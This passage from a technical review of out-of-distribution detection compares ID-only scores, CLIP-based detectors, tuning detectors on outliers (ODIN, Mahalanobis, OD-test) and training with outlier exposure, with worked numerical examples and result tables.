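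Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, found a similar gap using a different signal, how a network's features move when some of its internal components are switched off. In 19 tests, a linear classifier trained with outlier labels reached an AUROC of 0.87 to 1.00, and no detector fitted to ID data alone closed the gap. The title overstates some of the results. When Balachandran held out four document types in turn, Mahalanobis distance reached 0.86 to 0.94, compared with 0.96 to 0.99 for the classifier with labels. The gap was much wider for newsgroup posts about Mac hardware, where detectors without labels reached only 0.51 to 0.60 and the classifier reached 0.88.

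In the same work, the detector's AUROC on office memos was at first 0.326 because the test mistakenly counted memos as outliers, although the network and the detector had both used memos as ID data. After Balachandran removed memos from the training data, the AUROC rose to 0.911.

### Density models that fit better and detect worse

A generative density model learns a density p(x) over inputs, and the detection score is log p(x). The one-dimensional example showed that even a perfect density model can rank outliers badly, but one might still hope that better models usually make better detectors.

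Li and colleagues tested this on ImageNet features using the density model behind the Mahalanobis score, a mixture of bell curves with one for each class. They gradually replaced the model's estimated covariance with the identity matrix, which ignores how the features vary. The model fitted ID data worse at every step, yet its AUROC on ImageNet-OOD rose steadily. The two-direction example suggests that this happened because replacing Σ with the identity restores the weight of high-variance directions. Balachandran also attributes part of the missing performance to outliers that differ from ID data in those directions.

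The pattern was less regular for RealNVP, a family of generative models that Li and colleagues trained on photographs of celebrities' faces and tested on CIFAR-10. The models with the poorest fit also detected poorly, and as the fit improved, the AUROC rose and then fell. So a better fit can help, but there's no reason to expect the best density model to be the best detector.

Density models fail partly because they capture details that are irrelevant to whether an input is an outlier. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018), which examined the house-number failure, concluded that the models it tested seemed to capture low-level statistics rather than meaning. Li and colleagues give the example of an ID dataset with 1,000 breeds of dog and ten breeds of cat. If dogs and cats are equally common overall, each dog breed is 100 times rarer than each cat breed. A model that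 captured breeds accurately would treat every dog as more of an outlier than any cat, which doesn't help detect actual outliers such as aeroplanes.

Newer generative models still have this problem. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images, and the size of its errors gives an approximate density score. Li and colleagues found that a diffusion model trained on ImageNet detected iNaturalist images reasonably well but failed badly on textures. It often reconstructed noisy textures accurately, although its training data did not include the texture dataset.

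A popular alternative is to test whether an input is typical instead of whether its density is high. In a standard normal distribution with d dimensions, nearly all points lie at a distance of about √d from the centre when d is large. The centre has the highest density, but its distance of 0 is atypical. The average of a point's coordinates, however, is close to 0 for nearly all points, so the centre is typical by that measure. The result depends on which property the developer measures, and ID data alone doesn't determine which one to use.

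### Scores for language models

The same scores apply to text classifiers. Li and colleagues tested BART, a language model trained on Multi-NLI to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. BART was 96.3% accurate on Multi-NLI. On SNLI, whose sentences come from image captions, all four output scores had an FPR95 of 95 to 96%, no better than chance. On QNLI, which is made from questions and Wikipedia passages, FPR95 ranged from 83 to 88%.

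SNLI uses the same three labels as Multi-NLI, so this is mainly a covariate shift, like the blurred cat, and the SNLI result is less damaging than it looks. The QNLI result is better evidence of a missed outlier because QNLI is a different task.

Text-generating language models often have no fixed set of classes, so developers need other scores. One option is perplexity, which is low when the model gives its own output a high probability. In *AP-OOD*, Hofmann, Huber and colleagues (2026) tested perplexity on a model trained to summarise BBC news. On articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, it had an AUROC of 42%, worse than chance. They mention an earlier finding that such a model often summarises CNN articles as "All images are copyrighted". A model can give a stock sentence like that a very high probability, which may partly explain the low AUROC.

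Feature distances did better, but the usual method averages the feature vectors of all the tokens (words or parts of words) in a text, and Hofmann and colleagues show how this can hide an outlier. Suppose every ID text has one token near (1, 1) and one near (−1, −1), and every outlier has one near (−1, 1) and one near (1, −1). Both pairs average to about (0, 0), so a distance between averages cannot separate outliers from ID texts. Their detector instead learns several directions from ID data and, for each direction, gives more weight to the tokens that align with it.

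This greatly improved detection for summarisation. With features from the part of the model that reads the input, the average FPR95 over four outlier datasets was 39.7% for Mahalanobis distance, 27.8% for the best earlier method and 4.7% for the new detector. For English-to-French translation, the improvement was much smaller, from 77.1% to 70.4%. None of these detectors used outliers for training, so the summarisation result shows that earlier ID-only scores were weak partly because of how they used the features.

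### The case for doing without outliers

Li and colleagues conclude that supervised classifiers are the wrong tool for detecting new classes, because they are not trained to do it. Their evidence equally supports the narrower claim that these scores are unreliable when outliers are close to the ID data, and that no single score is best everywhere. At an average FPR95 of 66.5%, a detector still catches about a third of outliers while flagging 5% of ID inputs, whereas a random score would catch only 5% of outliers. Such a detector is useful as a low-compute first filter, but not as the only safeguard.

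Another reason to build a detector without outliers is that the chosen directions fail to carry over. A developer cannot tune a score to the wrong outliers if none of its settings depend on outliers.

These detectors also add little computation. The softmax and energy scores need only the logits the classifier has already computed. The Mahalanobis detector stores one mean per class and one matrix. The nearest-neighbour detector needs more computation because it has to search the stored features of the training images. None of these basic versions needs the extra backward pass that ODIN uses to alter its inputs.

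Larger pretrained networks also improve the scores. In tests by Li and colleagues, the softmax score's FPR95 on ImageNet-OOD fell from 83% with a small network, ResNet-18, to 56% with DINOv2 ViT-G. On textures it fell from 71% to 48%. Across 54 networks, AUROC rose roughly with classification accuracy until accuracy reached about 75%, after which the pretraining data mattered more.

Methods that use more of the network can do better still. In *Representation Trajectories Matters*, De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2026) trained a small network on ID images to predict each layer's features from those of the layer before, and treated large prediction errors as evidence of an outlier. They then took a final-layer score and added the part of this evidence that it did not already contain.

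De la Jara and colleagues tested the addition on 38 pretrained networks with four ID datasets, making 152 comparisons. It lowered the FPR95 of a recent Mahalanobis variant in 131 comparisons, and the average reduction across all 152 was 4.3 points. The nearest-neighbour score improved in 127, with an average reduction of 8.8 points. The Mahalanobis variant improved in every CIFAR comparison but not in about a quarter of the ImageNet ones. The remaining weakness was concentrated in the hardest near outliers, where the gain was smallest. The standard scores evidently don't use all the useful information in ID data.

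### Whether pretraining is hidden exposure to outliers

Larger pretrained networks improve detection, but detectors that use them may not rely on ID data alone. A developer may fit a detector using only images of cats and dogs, but if the network's pretraining included millions of web photographs, some of them probably showed aeroplanes.

CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the web, makes the question especially pressing. It turns images and texts into vectors, with matching pairs close together. A developer can build a classifier by writing "a photo of a cat" and "a photo of a dog" and comparing each image with both texts. The simplest CLIP detector, MCM, uses the largest softmax probability over these comparisons:

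S(x) = maxₖ exp(cos(v, tₖ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(cos(v, tⱼ)/τ),

where v is the image vector, tₖ is the text vector for class k, and τ is a temperature. It needs no training images from the developer, so the list of class names, rather than the network's training data, determines what counts as ID.

Other CLIP detectors add texts for things outside the ID classes. Suppose an aeroplane photograph has a cosine of 0.22 with the cat text and 0.20 with the dog text. If τ is 0.01, its score is 0.88. Adding "a photo of an aeroplane", which has a cosine of 0.28, to the denominator lowers the score to below 0.01. This uses no outlier images, but the developer has to guess in words what the outliers might be. NegLabel draws a large set of such words from text databases, and another method asks a language model for categories that look like each ID class.

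The extra words help on standard tests. *OODD* (2025) reports that, with ImageNet-1K as ID data, NegLabel had an FPR95 of 2% on iNaturalist and 44% on textures, compared with 31% and 58% for MCM. In *An Empirical Analysis of VLM-based OOD Detection*, Lee, Cao and colleagues (2025) found that detectors using image-text models outperformed image-only ones. The image-text detectors held up under common image noise but were highly sensitive to the wording of the texts, so the wording is another setting that a developer has to choose without outliers.

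In *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) warn that these results may be inflated, because CLIP's pretraining can include the categories that the tests treat as unseen. The 54-network comparison by Li, Lu and colleagues directly supports a pretraining effect. AUROC on ImageNet-OOD was much higher for networks whose pretraining included ImageNet-21K, the source of those outliers, than for similar networks with almost the same accuracy on ID images.

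But exposure does not always help. Miyai, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Can Pre-trained Networks Detect Familiar Out-of-Distribution Data?*, compared networks pretrained on the same ImageNet images with and without class labels. They trained a new final layer on CIFAR-10 and used other ImageNet photographs as outliers. The softmax score had an AUROC of 96% after pretraining with labels, but only 69 to 86% after three kinds of pretraining without them. The networks' accuracy on CIFAR-10 was about the same. CLIP, with a final layer trained the same way, reached an AUROC of 61%.

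Miyai and colleagues' explanation is that pretraining with labels gathers each class into a tight cluster, including classes that later become outliers. The clusters of these later outliers tend to lie outside the regions that the new classifier confidently assigns to ID classes. Pretraining without labels leaves the same images more scattered, so some of them fall inside those regions. Labelled pretraining thus resembles training on labelled outliers more closely than web-scale pretraining does, although nobody marked the images as outliers at the time.

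The choice of score also matters. When Miyai and colleagues applied the nearest-neighbour score directly to the pretrained features, the AUROC with CIFAR data rose to almost 100% for every kind of pretraining. This probably overstates how well the method works, because CIFAR images are tiny and blurry when enlarged, while the outliers were ordinary photographs. When the ID data was Caltech-101, a set of larger photographs, the nearest-neighbour score had an AUROC of 96 to 98% on the ResNets. For the ResNet pretrained with labels, this was less than half a point better than softmax.

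A fair test of hidden exposure would keep the network and the ID data fixed and remove everything resembling the outliers from pretraining. None of these comparisons does that for CLIP. *An Evidence-Based Post-Hoc Adjustment Framework for Anomaly Detection Under Data Contamination* (2025) considers the overlap between CLIP's training data and anomaly-detection tests, and attributes CLIP's success mainly to generalisation rather than memorisation. But even if CLIP had not memorised the test images, it could still have learned the outlier categories from other photographs.

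Specialised subjects offer an indirect test because web data covers them less thoroughly. *COOkeD* (2025) found that CLIP without further training was very poor at detecting near outliers among texture images, and that a small ResNet-18 trained on textures did much better. CLIP's scores on everyday photographs are therefore weak evidence of how it will perform on medical scans or images of factory parts.

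## Outliers used to tune a detector

A developer who trains a classifier on ID data alone may still need outliers to tune the detector. Most detectors have settings, such as the size of an input perturbation or the weight of each network layer in the score, and developers often pick the values that best separate ID data from a sample of outliers.

### How ODIN uses outliers

ODIN, the detector from Liang and colleagues, changes the softmax score in two ways, the first of which is to divide every logit by a temperature T. The temperature doesn't change the predicted class, but it can change how the score ranks inputs when there are three or more classes. With two classes the ranking stays the same, because the score always rises with the gap between the two logits.

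Suppose a classifier of dogs, cats and trucks gives a photograph of a dog logits of 10 for dog, 8 for cat and 0 for truck, because dogs look more like cats than trucks. It gives an aeroplane 10 for truck and 5 for each animal. At T = 1 the dog scores 0.88 and the aeroplane 0.99, so the aeroplane scores higher even though it belongs to none of the classes. At T = 1000 the dog scores 0.33467 and the aeroplane 0.33445. The dog now scores higher, and a suitable threshold can separate the two despite the tiny margin.

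At high temperatures the score rises with U₁ − U₂/(2T), where U₁ is the average gap between the largest logit and the others, and U₂ is the average squared gap. U₁ is 6 for the dog and 5 for the aeroplane. Liang and colleagues found that U₁ tends to be larger for ID images. But among images with the same U₁, ID images tend to have a larger U₂, which lowers their score. A high temperature helps because it makes the U₂ term negligible.

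The second change is the input perturbation of size ε. For small ε, it raises the logarithm of the score by about ε times the sum of the absolute slopes over all pixels. This sum tends to be larger for ID images, so their scores tend to rise more than those of outliers. If ε is too large, the approximation no longer holds and detection gets worse.

Neither change requires outliers, but Liang and colleagues used them to choose T and ε. For each outlier dataset in their test, they kept the combination with the lowest FPR95 on a sample from that same dataset. One of these datasets was TinyImageNet, a set of ImageNet photographs from 200 classes, here shrunk to the size of CIFAR images. With a DenseNet (a type of image network) trained on CIFAR-10, ODIN lowered the FPR95 on these photographs from 40.8% to 7.5%.

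ODIN's best settings depended on the outliers. In another experiment, Liang and colleagues trained a DenseNet on 80 of the CIFAR-100 classes and used the other 20 as outliers. The best settings for these near outliers were T = 1 and ε = 0.0002, compared with T = 1000 and ε = 0.0022 for TinyImageNet. The softmax score had an FPR95 of 84% on both. Tuned ODIN lowered it to 46% on TinyImageNet but only to 81% on the 20 classes. Tuning even on outliers from the test distribution therefore helped little when the score could not separate them from the training classes.

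Liang and colleagues tuned ODIN on each of seven outlier datasets in turn and tested it on all of them. For the DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, six of the seven led to identical results. Tuning on the other, a set of small patches cut from photographs of scenes, raised the FPR95 on TinyImageNet from 7.5% to 14.9%, still far better than the softmax score's 40.7%. They suggest that the choice of tuning outliers is unimportant, but all seven datasets consisted of noise or of pictures from ImageNet and scene collections. None was as close to the ID data as the 20 held-out classes, so the experiment doesn't show that settings carry over between near and far outliers.

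### The Mahalanobis detector with fitted weights

The basic Mahalanobis score uses the features of a single layer. The full detector, which Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, introduced, uses many layers. At each layer ℓ, it perturbs the input in the direction that raises the score, then computes the score Mₗ. The final score is a weighted sum:

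S(x) = Σₗ αₗ Mₗ(x).

Logistic regression uses examples labelled as ID or outlier to fit the weights αₗ and a constant b, so that 1/(1 + e^−(S + b)) is close to 1 for ID inputs and close to 0 for outliers. A layer that doesn't separate the two groups gets a weight near zero. For each test, Lee and colleagues used 1,000 ID images and 1,000 images from the test's own outlier dataset to fit the weights and choose the size of the perturbation.

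These additions account for much of the detector's performance. With a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 and house numbers as outliers, the basic score had an FPR95 of 45%. Adding the perturbation reduced it to 8%, adding the other layers instead reduced it to 9%, and adding both reduced it to 4%. The softmax score had an FPR95 of 68%, and ODIN had one of 13%. The experiment doesn't separate the benefit of using more layers from that of knowing the outliers, because it introduced the additions and the tuning together.

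Lee and colleagues acknowledged that a developer may have no outliers, so they repeated the tuning with adversarial examples made from ID images. The table gives the AUROC in percent for a ResNet. LSUN is a collection of scene photographs.

| ID data and test outliers | ODIN, tuned on test outliers | ODIN, tuned on adversarial examples | Mahalanobis, tuned on test outliers | Mahalanobis, tuned on adversarial examples |
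|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, house numbers | 96.7 | 86.5 | 99.1 | 95.5 |
| CIFAR-10, TinyImageNet | 94.0 | 93.9 | 99.5 | 99.0 |
| CIFAR-100, house numbers | 93.9 | 72.0 | 98.4 | 84.4 |
| CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet | 87.6 | 83.6 | 98.2 | 87.9 |
| CIFAR-100, LSUN | 85.6 | 81.9 | 98.2 | 82.3 |

They conclude that the Mahalanobis detector maintains its performance without outliers. This fairly describes the CIFAR-10 results but not the CIFAR-100 ones. In the third row, the share of house numbers that the detector wrongly accepted rose from 8% to 58%. ODIN did worse there than the plain softmax score, which had an AUROC of 79.5%. Yet with a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100, the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC on LSUN fell only from 98.0% to 97.9%. How well adversarial examples work as tuning data therefore depends on both the network and the outliers.

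One plausible reason is that an adversarial image of a cat still shows a cat. It differs from the original image by a faint pattern spread across the pixels, and the layers that respond to this pattern may not be the ones that respond to house numbers. Creating adversarial examples also requires choosing the size of the change, and Techapanurak and colleagues object that Lee and colleagues do not discuss how to choose it.

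### A test with three datasets

Shafaei and colleagues designed a test called OD-test to measure how a tuned detector performs on outliers of a different kind. It gives each of three datasets a separate role:

- The source dataset is the ID data, which trains the network.
- The validation dataset contains the outliers that the developer uses to choose the detector's settings, including its threshold.
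- The target dataset contains other outliers, which appear only in the final measurement.

To test the softmax score, one might take a classifier trained on CIFAR-10 and find the threshold that best separates held-out CIFAR-10 images from handwritten digits. One would then apply this threshold to new CIFAR-10 images and pictures of clothing, and count the correct decisions. Both groups have equal weight, so guessing gives an accuracy of 50%.

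Shafaei and colleagues used six datasets as sources and drew outliers from these, a seventh dataset and two kinds of noise. This gave 46 usable pairs for the conventional test, which uses the same outlier dataset for tuning and testing, and 308 usable triplets for OD-test. They ran 34 versions of the methods on every triplet, for more than 10,000 experiments.

An ordinary binary classifier, trained to tell the source data from the validation outliers, was almost perfect on new images from the same two datasets, so the conventional test would have ranked it among the best methods. On a third dataset, its average accuracy fell to 68% with either of two network designs.

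ODIN was the best method on the larger and more varied images, but its average accuracy there was still below 80%. On average, the simple method of comparing raw pixels with the nearest training image beat both the softmax score and an ensemble of five networks. A generative density model did worse than guessing in some settings.

Some of the lost accuracy comes from the threshold rather than the score. Suppose every ID image scores 0.9 and every validation outlier scores 0.1, so the developer sets the threshold at 0.5. If all the target outliers score 0.6, the detector accepts them all and its accuracy is 50%, although its AUROC is 1. A developer who set the threshold from ID data would avoid this error. OD-test's accuracies therefore understate how well the scores separate ID images from outliers, but they fairly measure how a detector performs when someone tunes all of it on the wrong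 outliers.

### Why more freedom to fit costs more

Shafaei and colleagues found that the conventional test overestimated accuracy most for the methods with the most freedom to fit the validation outliers. They relate this to the bias–variance trade-off, in which a more flexible method fits its sample more closely, including features that do not recur elsewhere.

For example, suppose a detector uses a weighted sum of scores from two layers, and the two scores are independent and follow N(0, 1) on ID data. The tuning outliers average −4 on the first layer and look like ID data on the second. Another group of outliers looks like ID data on the first layer and averages −4 on the second. Logistic regression with ample tuning data would put all the weight on the first layer.

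| Layer weights | AUROC on the tuning outliers | AUROC on the other outliers |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.977 | 0.977 |
| Fitted to the tuning outliers | 0.998 | 0.500 |

Fitting the weights improves detection by two points on the outliers the developer has, but leaves the detector completely unable to detect the others. A method whose only setting is a threshold can't fail this way, because moving a threshold never changes the order of the scores. ODIN is somewhat more flexible, with two settings besides the threshold. The binary classifier fits all the weights of a deep network, so it can use anything that happens to distinguish the two datasets, such as sharpness or typical colours.

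Fitting the weights to the tuning outliers does harm only when the new outliers differ from them in the layer scores that the weights rely on. If the other group of outliers had also scored low on the first layer, the fitted weights would have worked better for it too.

### Mahalanobis results with the wrong tuning data

Techapanurak and colleagues repeated the three-dataset test with AUROC instead of accuracy, which removes the effect of the threshold. They tuned ODIN and the full Mahalanobis detector on one outlier dataset at a time and tested them on the others. They compared both with their own scaled cosine score, which has no settings to tune on outliers.

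The results below are percentages for a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100. Food-101 contains photographs of dishes. The columns marked "other outliers" average over all the tuning datasets except the one in the test.

| Test outliers | Softmax | ODIN, tuned on test outliers | ODIN, tuned on other outliers | Mahalanobis, tuned on test outliers | Mahalanobis, tuned on other outliers | Scaled cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
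| House numbers | 77.4 | 91.6 | 80.2 | 96.5 | 68.9 | 96.9 |
| TinyImageNet | 77.1 | 88.1 | 86.1 | 96.8 | 75.3 | 97.8 |
| Food-101 | 84.4 | 90.8 | 83.9 | 67.1 | 62.7 | 90.8 |

(The caption of the original table describes its rows as tuning datasets, but the softmax and cosine figures match those for the test datasets.)

On house numbers, the Mahalanobis detector went from performing far better than the softmax score to performing worse. Its results there averaged 69% with a standard deviation of almost 30 points, which is possible only if some of them were worse than chance. ODIN's performance fell less, as one would expect from a detector with fewer settings.

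No tuning dataset was best for detecting every kind of outlier. Scene photographs and random noise were among the best for detecting TinyImageNet with another network, while handwritten digits and printed letters were the best for detecting pictures of clothing. A developer would therefore have to know roughly what kind of outlier to expect to choose one well.

How much the choice of tuning data mattered also depended on the network and the ID data. With a Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC on house numbers fell only from 99.3% with the right tuning data to an average of 98.6% with the wrong data.

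The scaled cosine score was at least as good as the best tuned method in the first two rows and tied with it in the third. But with a Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, the Mahalanobis detector tuned on TinyImageNet did better on that dataset, reaching 97.8% against 95.8% for the cosine score. Knowing the outliers gave the detector a two-point advantage in that case, but it could lose far more when tuned on the wrong ones.

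A score without settings can still depend on outliers through its design. Techapanurak and colleagues switched off weight decay, a penalty on large weights, in the network's last layer. In an ablation, they measured the benefit on TinyImageNet, which was also one of the test datasets. On CIFAR-100, the change raised the AUROC from 91.3% to 95.8%. This dependence is much weaker than fitting a new set of weights for each test, because the same design was used for every outlier dataset.

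### Tuning on in-distribution data only

A developer can also keep the settings and choose them without outliers. In *Generalized ODIN*, Hsu and colleagues fixed the temperature at 1000, since Liang and colleagues had found little benefit beyond that. For the Mahalanobis detector they gave every layer the same weight. That left the size of the perturbation, which they chose from six values to make the total score of held-out ID images as high as possible:

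ε* = argmax over ε of Σ S(x̂), where x̂ is the perturbed version of x.

They reason that the perturbation raises ID scores more than outlier scores, so the size that raises ID scores most should also separate the two groups well. But the rule doesn't use outlier scores, so it could select a size that raises both groups' scores equally.

With a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100 and house numbers as outliers, ODIN reached an AUROC of 93.8% and the Mahalanobis detector 97.2% when tuned on the test outliers. When tuned without outliers, they reached 85.6% and 89.9%. With a network trained on CIFAR-10 instead, the Mahalanobis detector lost only 0.1 points. With CIFAR-100 as the training set and TinyImageNet as outliers, ODIN scored higher when tuned without outliers, 91.1% against 85.2%. But Hsu and colleagues took the figures for tuning on outliers from Lee and colleagues, who had trained a separate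 copy of the network, so small differences mean little, and ODIN's higher score may be due to the different copy.

Hsu and colleagues also changed the classifier so that each logit is a quotient, hₖ(x)/g(x), where g(x) lies between 0 and 1. The detection score is the largest hₖ(x). The divisor g is meant to absorb the general uncertainty about whether an input is ID, although nothing in the training guarantees this. The most robust version uses a cosine for hₖ, so it closely resembles the scaled cosine score. Trained on CIFAR-100, it reached an AUROC of 95.9% on house numbers and 98.6% on TinyImageNet, close to or above those of the detectors that had used test outliers.

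Hsu and colleagues got a less favourable result on a harder test, in which they trained a network on photographs of 173 kinds of object and used photographs of 172 other kinds as outliers. The plain softmax score had an AUROC of 75.1%, ahead of ODIN at 69.9%, the new classifier at 69.8% and the Mahalanobis detector at 53.6%. When the outliers were sketches of the original 173 kinds, the new classifier led with 84.5%, against 75.5% for softmax. ID-only tuning worked well when the outliers looked different from the ID data, but it didn't help with new classes in the same style.

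### Fixed validation outliers and current practice

Benchmarks such as OpenOOD have since adopted a compromise, supplying a fixed set of validation outliers for each ID dataset, separate from the test outliers. *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification* (2026) gives the examples of TinyImageNet images for the CIFAR datasets and OpenImage-O for a 200-class version of ImageNet. A researcher chooses the detector's settings once, on the validation outliers, and keeps them for all the tests. This rules out ODIN's original procedure, in which each test dataset had its own settings.

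*Anti-coherence Regularized Absolute Scaling for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), published in October, still used labelled outliers, from OpenOOD's validation set, to tune its own detector and several others. These included ReAct, which clips unusually large feature values, and ASH, which sets small ones to zero. The paper tried three hyperparameter values for ReAct, seven for ASH and 80 combinations for its own detector. The larger search gives the new detector more opportunity to fit the validation outliers, which helps in the test if the test outliers are similar, though a larger search isn't unfair in itself when the test data is separate.

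Researchers also still choose different settings for different outliers. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) examines outliers with visible artefacts, such as ink marks on medical images of skin. For each type of artefact, the researchers selected the setting with the highest mean performance, from as many as 695 settings for the nearest-neighbour method. This is a reasonable way to estimate a method's best performance, but a deployed detector has to use the same setting for every artefact.

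Other recent work tunes detectors without real outliers. *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) chooses its settings by searching 32 combinations, with Gaussian noise in place of outliers. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) uses artificial outliers made from ID data to choose a single setting, N. The chosen value was close to the one real outliers would have given. Simply setting N to 20% of the number of classes also worked well. Substitute outliers are easiest to use when there is only one setting to choose and a broad range of values works well, so this success may not extend to detectors with many weights to fit.

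These papers are too few to show how common each practice is, but they show that tuning on labelled outliers continues in 2026 and is no longer the only option.

Using a fixed validation set makes a comparison consistent, but the result still depends on the set. Mondal and colleagues tuned several recent detectors on different datasets from OpenOOD, using two networks. FPR95 on the same test outliers varied so much with the tuning dataset that the ranking of the detectors could change. A detector may therefore lead a benchmark partly because of which validation outliers the benchmark uses.

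They then compared three ways of tuning a detector without being given outliers. Noise images and adversarial examples each worked in some cases, but neither was consistently better, and the results varied significantly with the level of noise. The third way, their own method, uses some of the training classes as outliers. For a classifier of ten animals, a developer would train several extra networks, each without two of the animals, and treat the missing two as outliers for that network. The developer then picks the settings that work best on average across these networks and applies them to the original classifier.

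For detectors with many settings, tuning on held-out classes was consistently better than tuning on noise or adversarial examples. For detectors with few settings, all three worked about equally well, as expected if the choice of tuning data matters more when there are more settings to fit. Using held-out classes requires training extra networks, each on fewer classes than the network in use.

Mondal and colleagues expect settings that detect held-out classes to work for far outliers too, because they consider held-out classes the harder case. Their results on standard benchmarks were comparable to those from tuning on given outliers. But ODIN is a counterexample. Its best settings for the 20 held-out CIFAR classes, T = 1 and ε = 0.0002, make it almost identical to the softmax score, which accepted 84% of TinyImageNet images, compared with 46% for a properly tuned ODIN.

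## Training on labelled outliers

ODIN and the Mahalanobis detector use outliers to choose settings for a network that has already learned its features. If those features don't separate wolves from dogs, changing the settings won't help. A developer with enough labelled outliers can train the network on them, which changes the features.

### Three loss functions

The most direct design adds an extra class. A classifier of cats and dogs gets a third output for "something else", and every auxiliary outlier gets that label, whatever it shows. With K ordinary classes, the loss is

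L = mean over ID data of −log p(y | x) + λ · mean over outliers of −log p(K+1 | x′),

where y is the correct class and λ sets the weight of the outliers. The detection score is usually 1 − p(K+1 | x).

Outlier exposure keeps the original K outputs and trains the network to be uncertain about outliers:

L = mean over ID data of −log p(y | x) + λ · mean over outliers of −(1/K) Σₖ log p(k | x′).

The second term is the cross-entropy between the uniform distribution and the network's prediction. If the cat-and-dog network gives a photograph of a car a 95% probability of being a cat, the term is 1.52. It falls to its minimum of 0.69 when the two probabilities are equal. The detector then uses the ordinary softmax score.

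The third design, energy fine-tuning, comes from *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*. It pushes the energy of ID data below a margin a and the energy of outliers above a higher margin b:

L = mean over ID data of −log p(y | x) + λ · (mean over ID data of max(0, E(x) − a)² + mean over outliers of max(0, b − E(x′))²).

Suppose a is −8 and b is −3. A photograph with logits of 3 and 0 has an energy of −3.05. The penalty is 24.5 if the photograph shows a cat and almost zero if it shows a car. Adding 5 to both logits would remove the cat's penalty without changing its class probabilities. The margins therefore constrain the overall size of the logits, which ordinary training does not.

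### The 2018 study of outlier exposure

Hendrycks and colleagues argued in 2018 that a large, varied collection of real outliers is enough for training, and that a network learns cues from it that carry over to outliers it has never seen. Many researchers had assumed that training outliers needed to be synthetic, or carefully chosen to lie close to the ID data.

"Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure" mostly fine-tuned classifiers that were already trained, using ten passes through the data for images and two for text. It set λ, the weight on the outlier loss, to 0.5 for images and 1 for text after testing on validation outliers for values that left ordinary accuracy almost unchanged. The auxiliary data came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of small pictures from the web; ImageNet-22K, which has photographs in about 22,000 classes, with the images in ImageNet-1K removed; and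 WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

The table gives the average AUROC of the softmax score, in percent, over many kinds of test outlier.

| ID data | Auxiliary outliers | Before exposure | After exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 80 Million Tiny Images | 98.0 | 100.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 80 Million Tiny Images | 89.3 | 97.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 80 Million Tiny Images | 73.1 | 87.9 |
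| TinyImageNet | ImageNet-22K | 64.9 | 92.2 |
| Places365 (scenes) | ImageNet-22K | 66.5 | 90.6 |
| Newsgroup posts | WikiText-2 | 82.7 | 97.7 |
| Questions | WikiText-2 | 82.1 | 99.3 |
| Film reviews | WikiText-2 | 61.6 | 89.3 |

For CIFAR-10, the share of ID images that the detector wrongly flagged while catching 95% of outliers fell from 34.9% to 9.5%.

The house-number classifier is the clearest evidence that cues learned from one kind of outlier carry over to others. Training it with web photographs as outliers also improved its detection of icons such as emojis, raising the AUROC from 96.4% to 99.8%. Outlier exposure also helped with the density models that assign higher density to house numbers than to their own training images. Hendrycks and colleagues fine-tuned one of these, PixelCNN++, with a loss that penalises it unless an outlier's density is lower than an ID image's by a set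 margin. With CIFAR-10 as ID data, its AUROC on house numbers rose from 15.8% to 75.8%, which means it still ranked about a quarter of the pairs of CIFAR-10 and house-number images wrongly.

Although the test outliers were new images to the network, it had probably trained on photographs of the same kinds of things. Even without the CIFAR images, a collection as large as 80 Million Tiny Images is likely to contain other photographs of chairs, for example.

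Variety in the auxiliary data mattered more than quantity. Cutting the number of tiny images to 50,000 barely changed detection. But when the auxiliary outliers for a CIFAR-100 classifier were CIFAR-10 images, which cover only ten classes, detection hardly improved. For a CIFAR-10 classifier trained with some of the CIFAR-100 classes as outliers, the area under the precision–recall curve, which takes account of how rare outliers are, was 78.5% with ten outlier classes, 85.1% with 30 and 85.3% with 50.

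### The score that each loss implies

Outlier exposure and the extra class use the same data but don't lead to the same detector. Bitterwolf and colleagues worked out what each loss would produce if training succeeded perfectly. For an input x, let p be the probability that x is ID rather than an auxiliary outlier, and let m be the highest class probability given that x is ID. (The value of p depends on the mix of ID data and outliers in training, including the weight λ.)

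With an extra class, a perfect network gives that class a probability of 1 − p, so the usual score is

s₁ = p.

This score rises with the density ratio, so it is the best possible one if the test outliers come from the same distribution as the auxiliary outliers. The developer could also ignore the extra output and take the largest of the other K probabilities, which gives

s₂ = p · m.

For outlier exposure, imagine that inputs like x appear many times in training. A share p of them are ID and carry class labels, and the rest are outliers with the uniform distribution as their target. The prediction with the lowest average cross-entropy is the average of these targets. The top class therefore gets pm + (1 − p)/K, which rearranges to

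s₃ = p(m − 1/K) + 1/K.

For energy fine-tuning, the average penalty at x is p(E − a)² + (1 − p)(b − E)² when E lies between the margins a and b. This penalty is smallest at E = pa + (1 − p)b. At this minimum, the detection score −E rises with p and doesn't depend on m, so it ranks inputs in the same order as s₁.

The scores can disagree about two inputs to a ten-class classifier. The first could easily be an outlier, but if it is in-distribution (ID), its class is clear, as with a wolf that looks very much like a dog. The second is almost certainly ID, but its class is unclear.

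| Score | p = 0.5, m = 0.9 | p = 0.9, m = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| s₁ | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| s₂ | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| s₃ | 0.50 | 0.46 |

The two inputs tie under s₂. Outlier exposure ranks the possible wolf higher, while the extra class ranks the ambiguous ID input much higher. s₃ subtracts 1/K from m, which gives the classifier's confidence more influence than it has in s₂. This difference shrinks as the number of classes grows, and with 1,000 classes the two inputs would almost tie under s₃ too.

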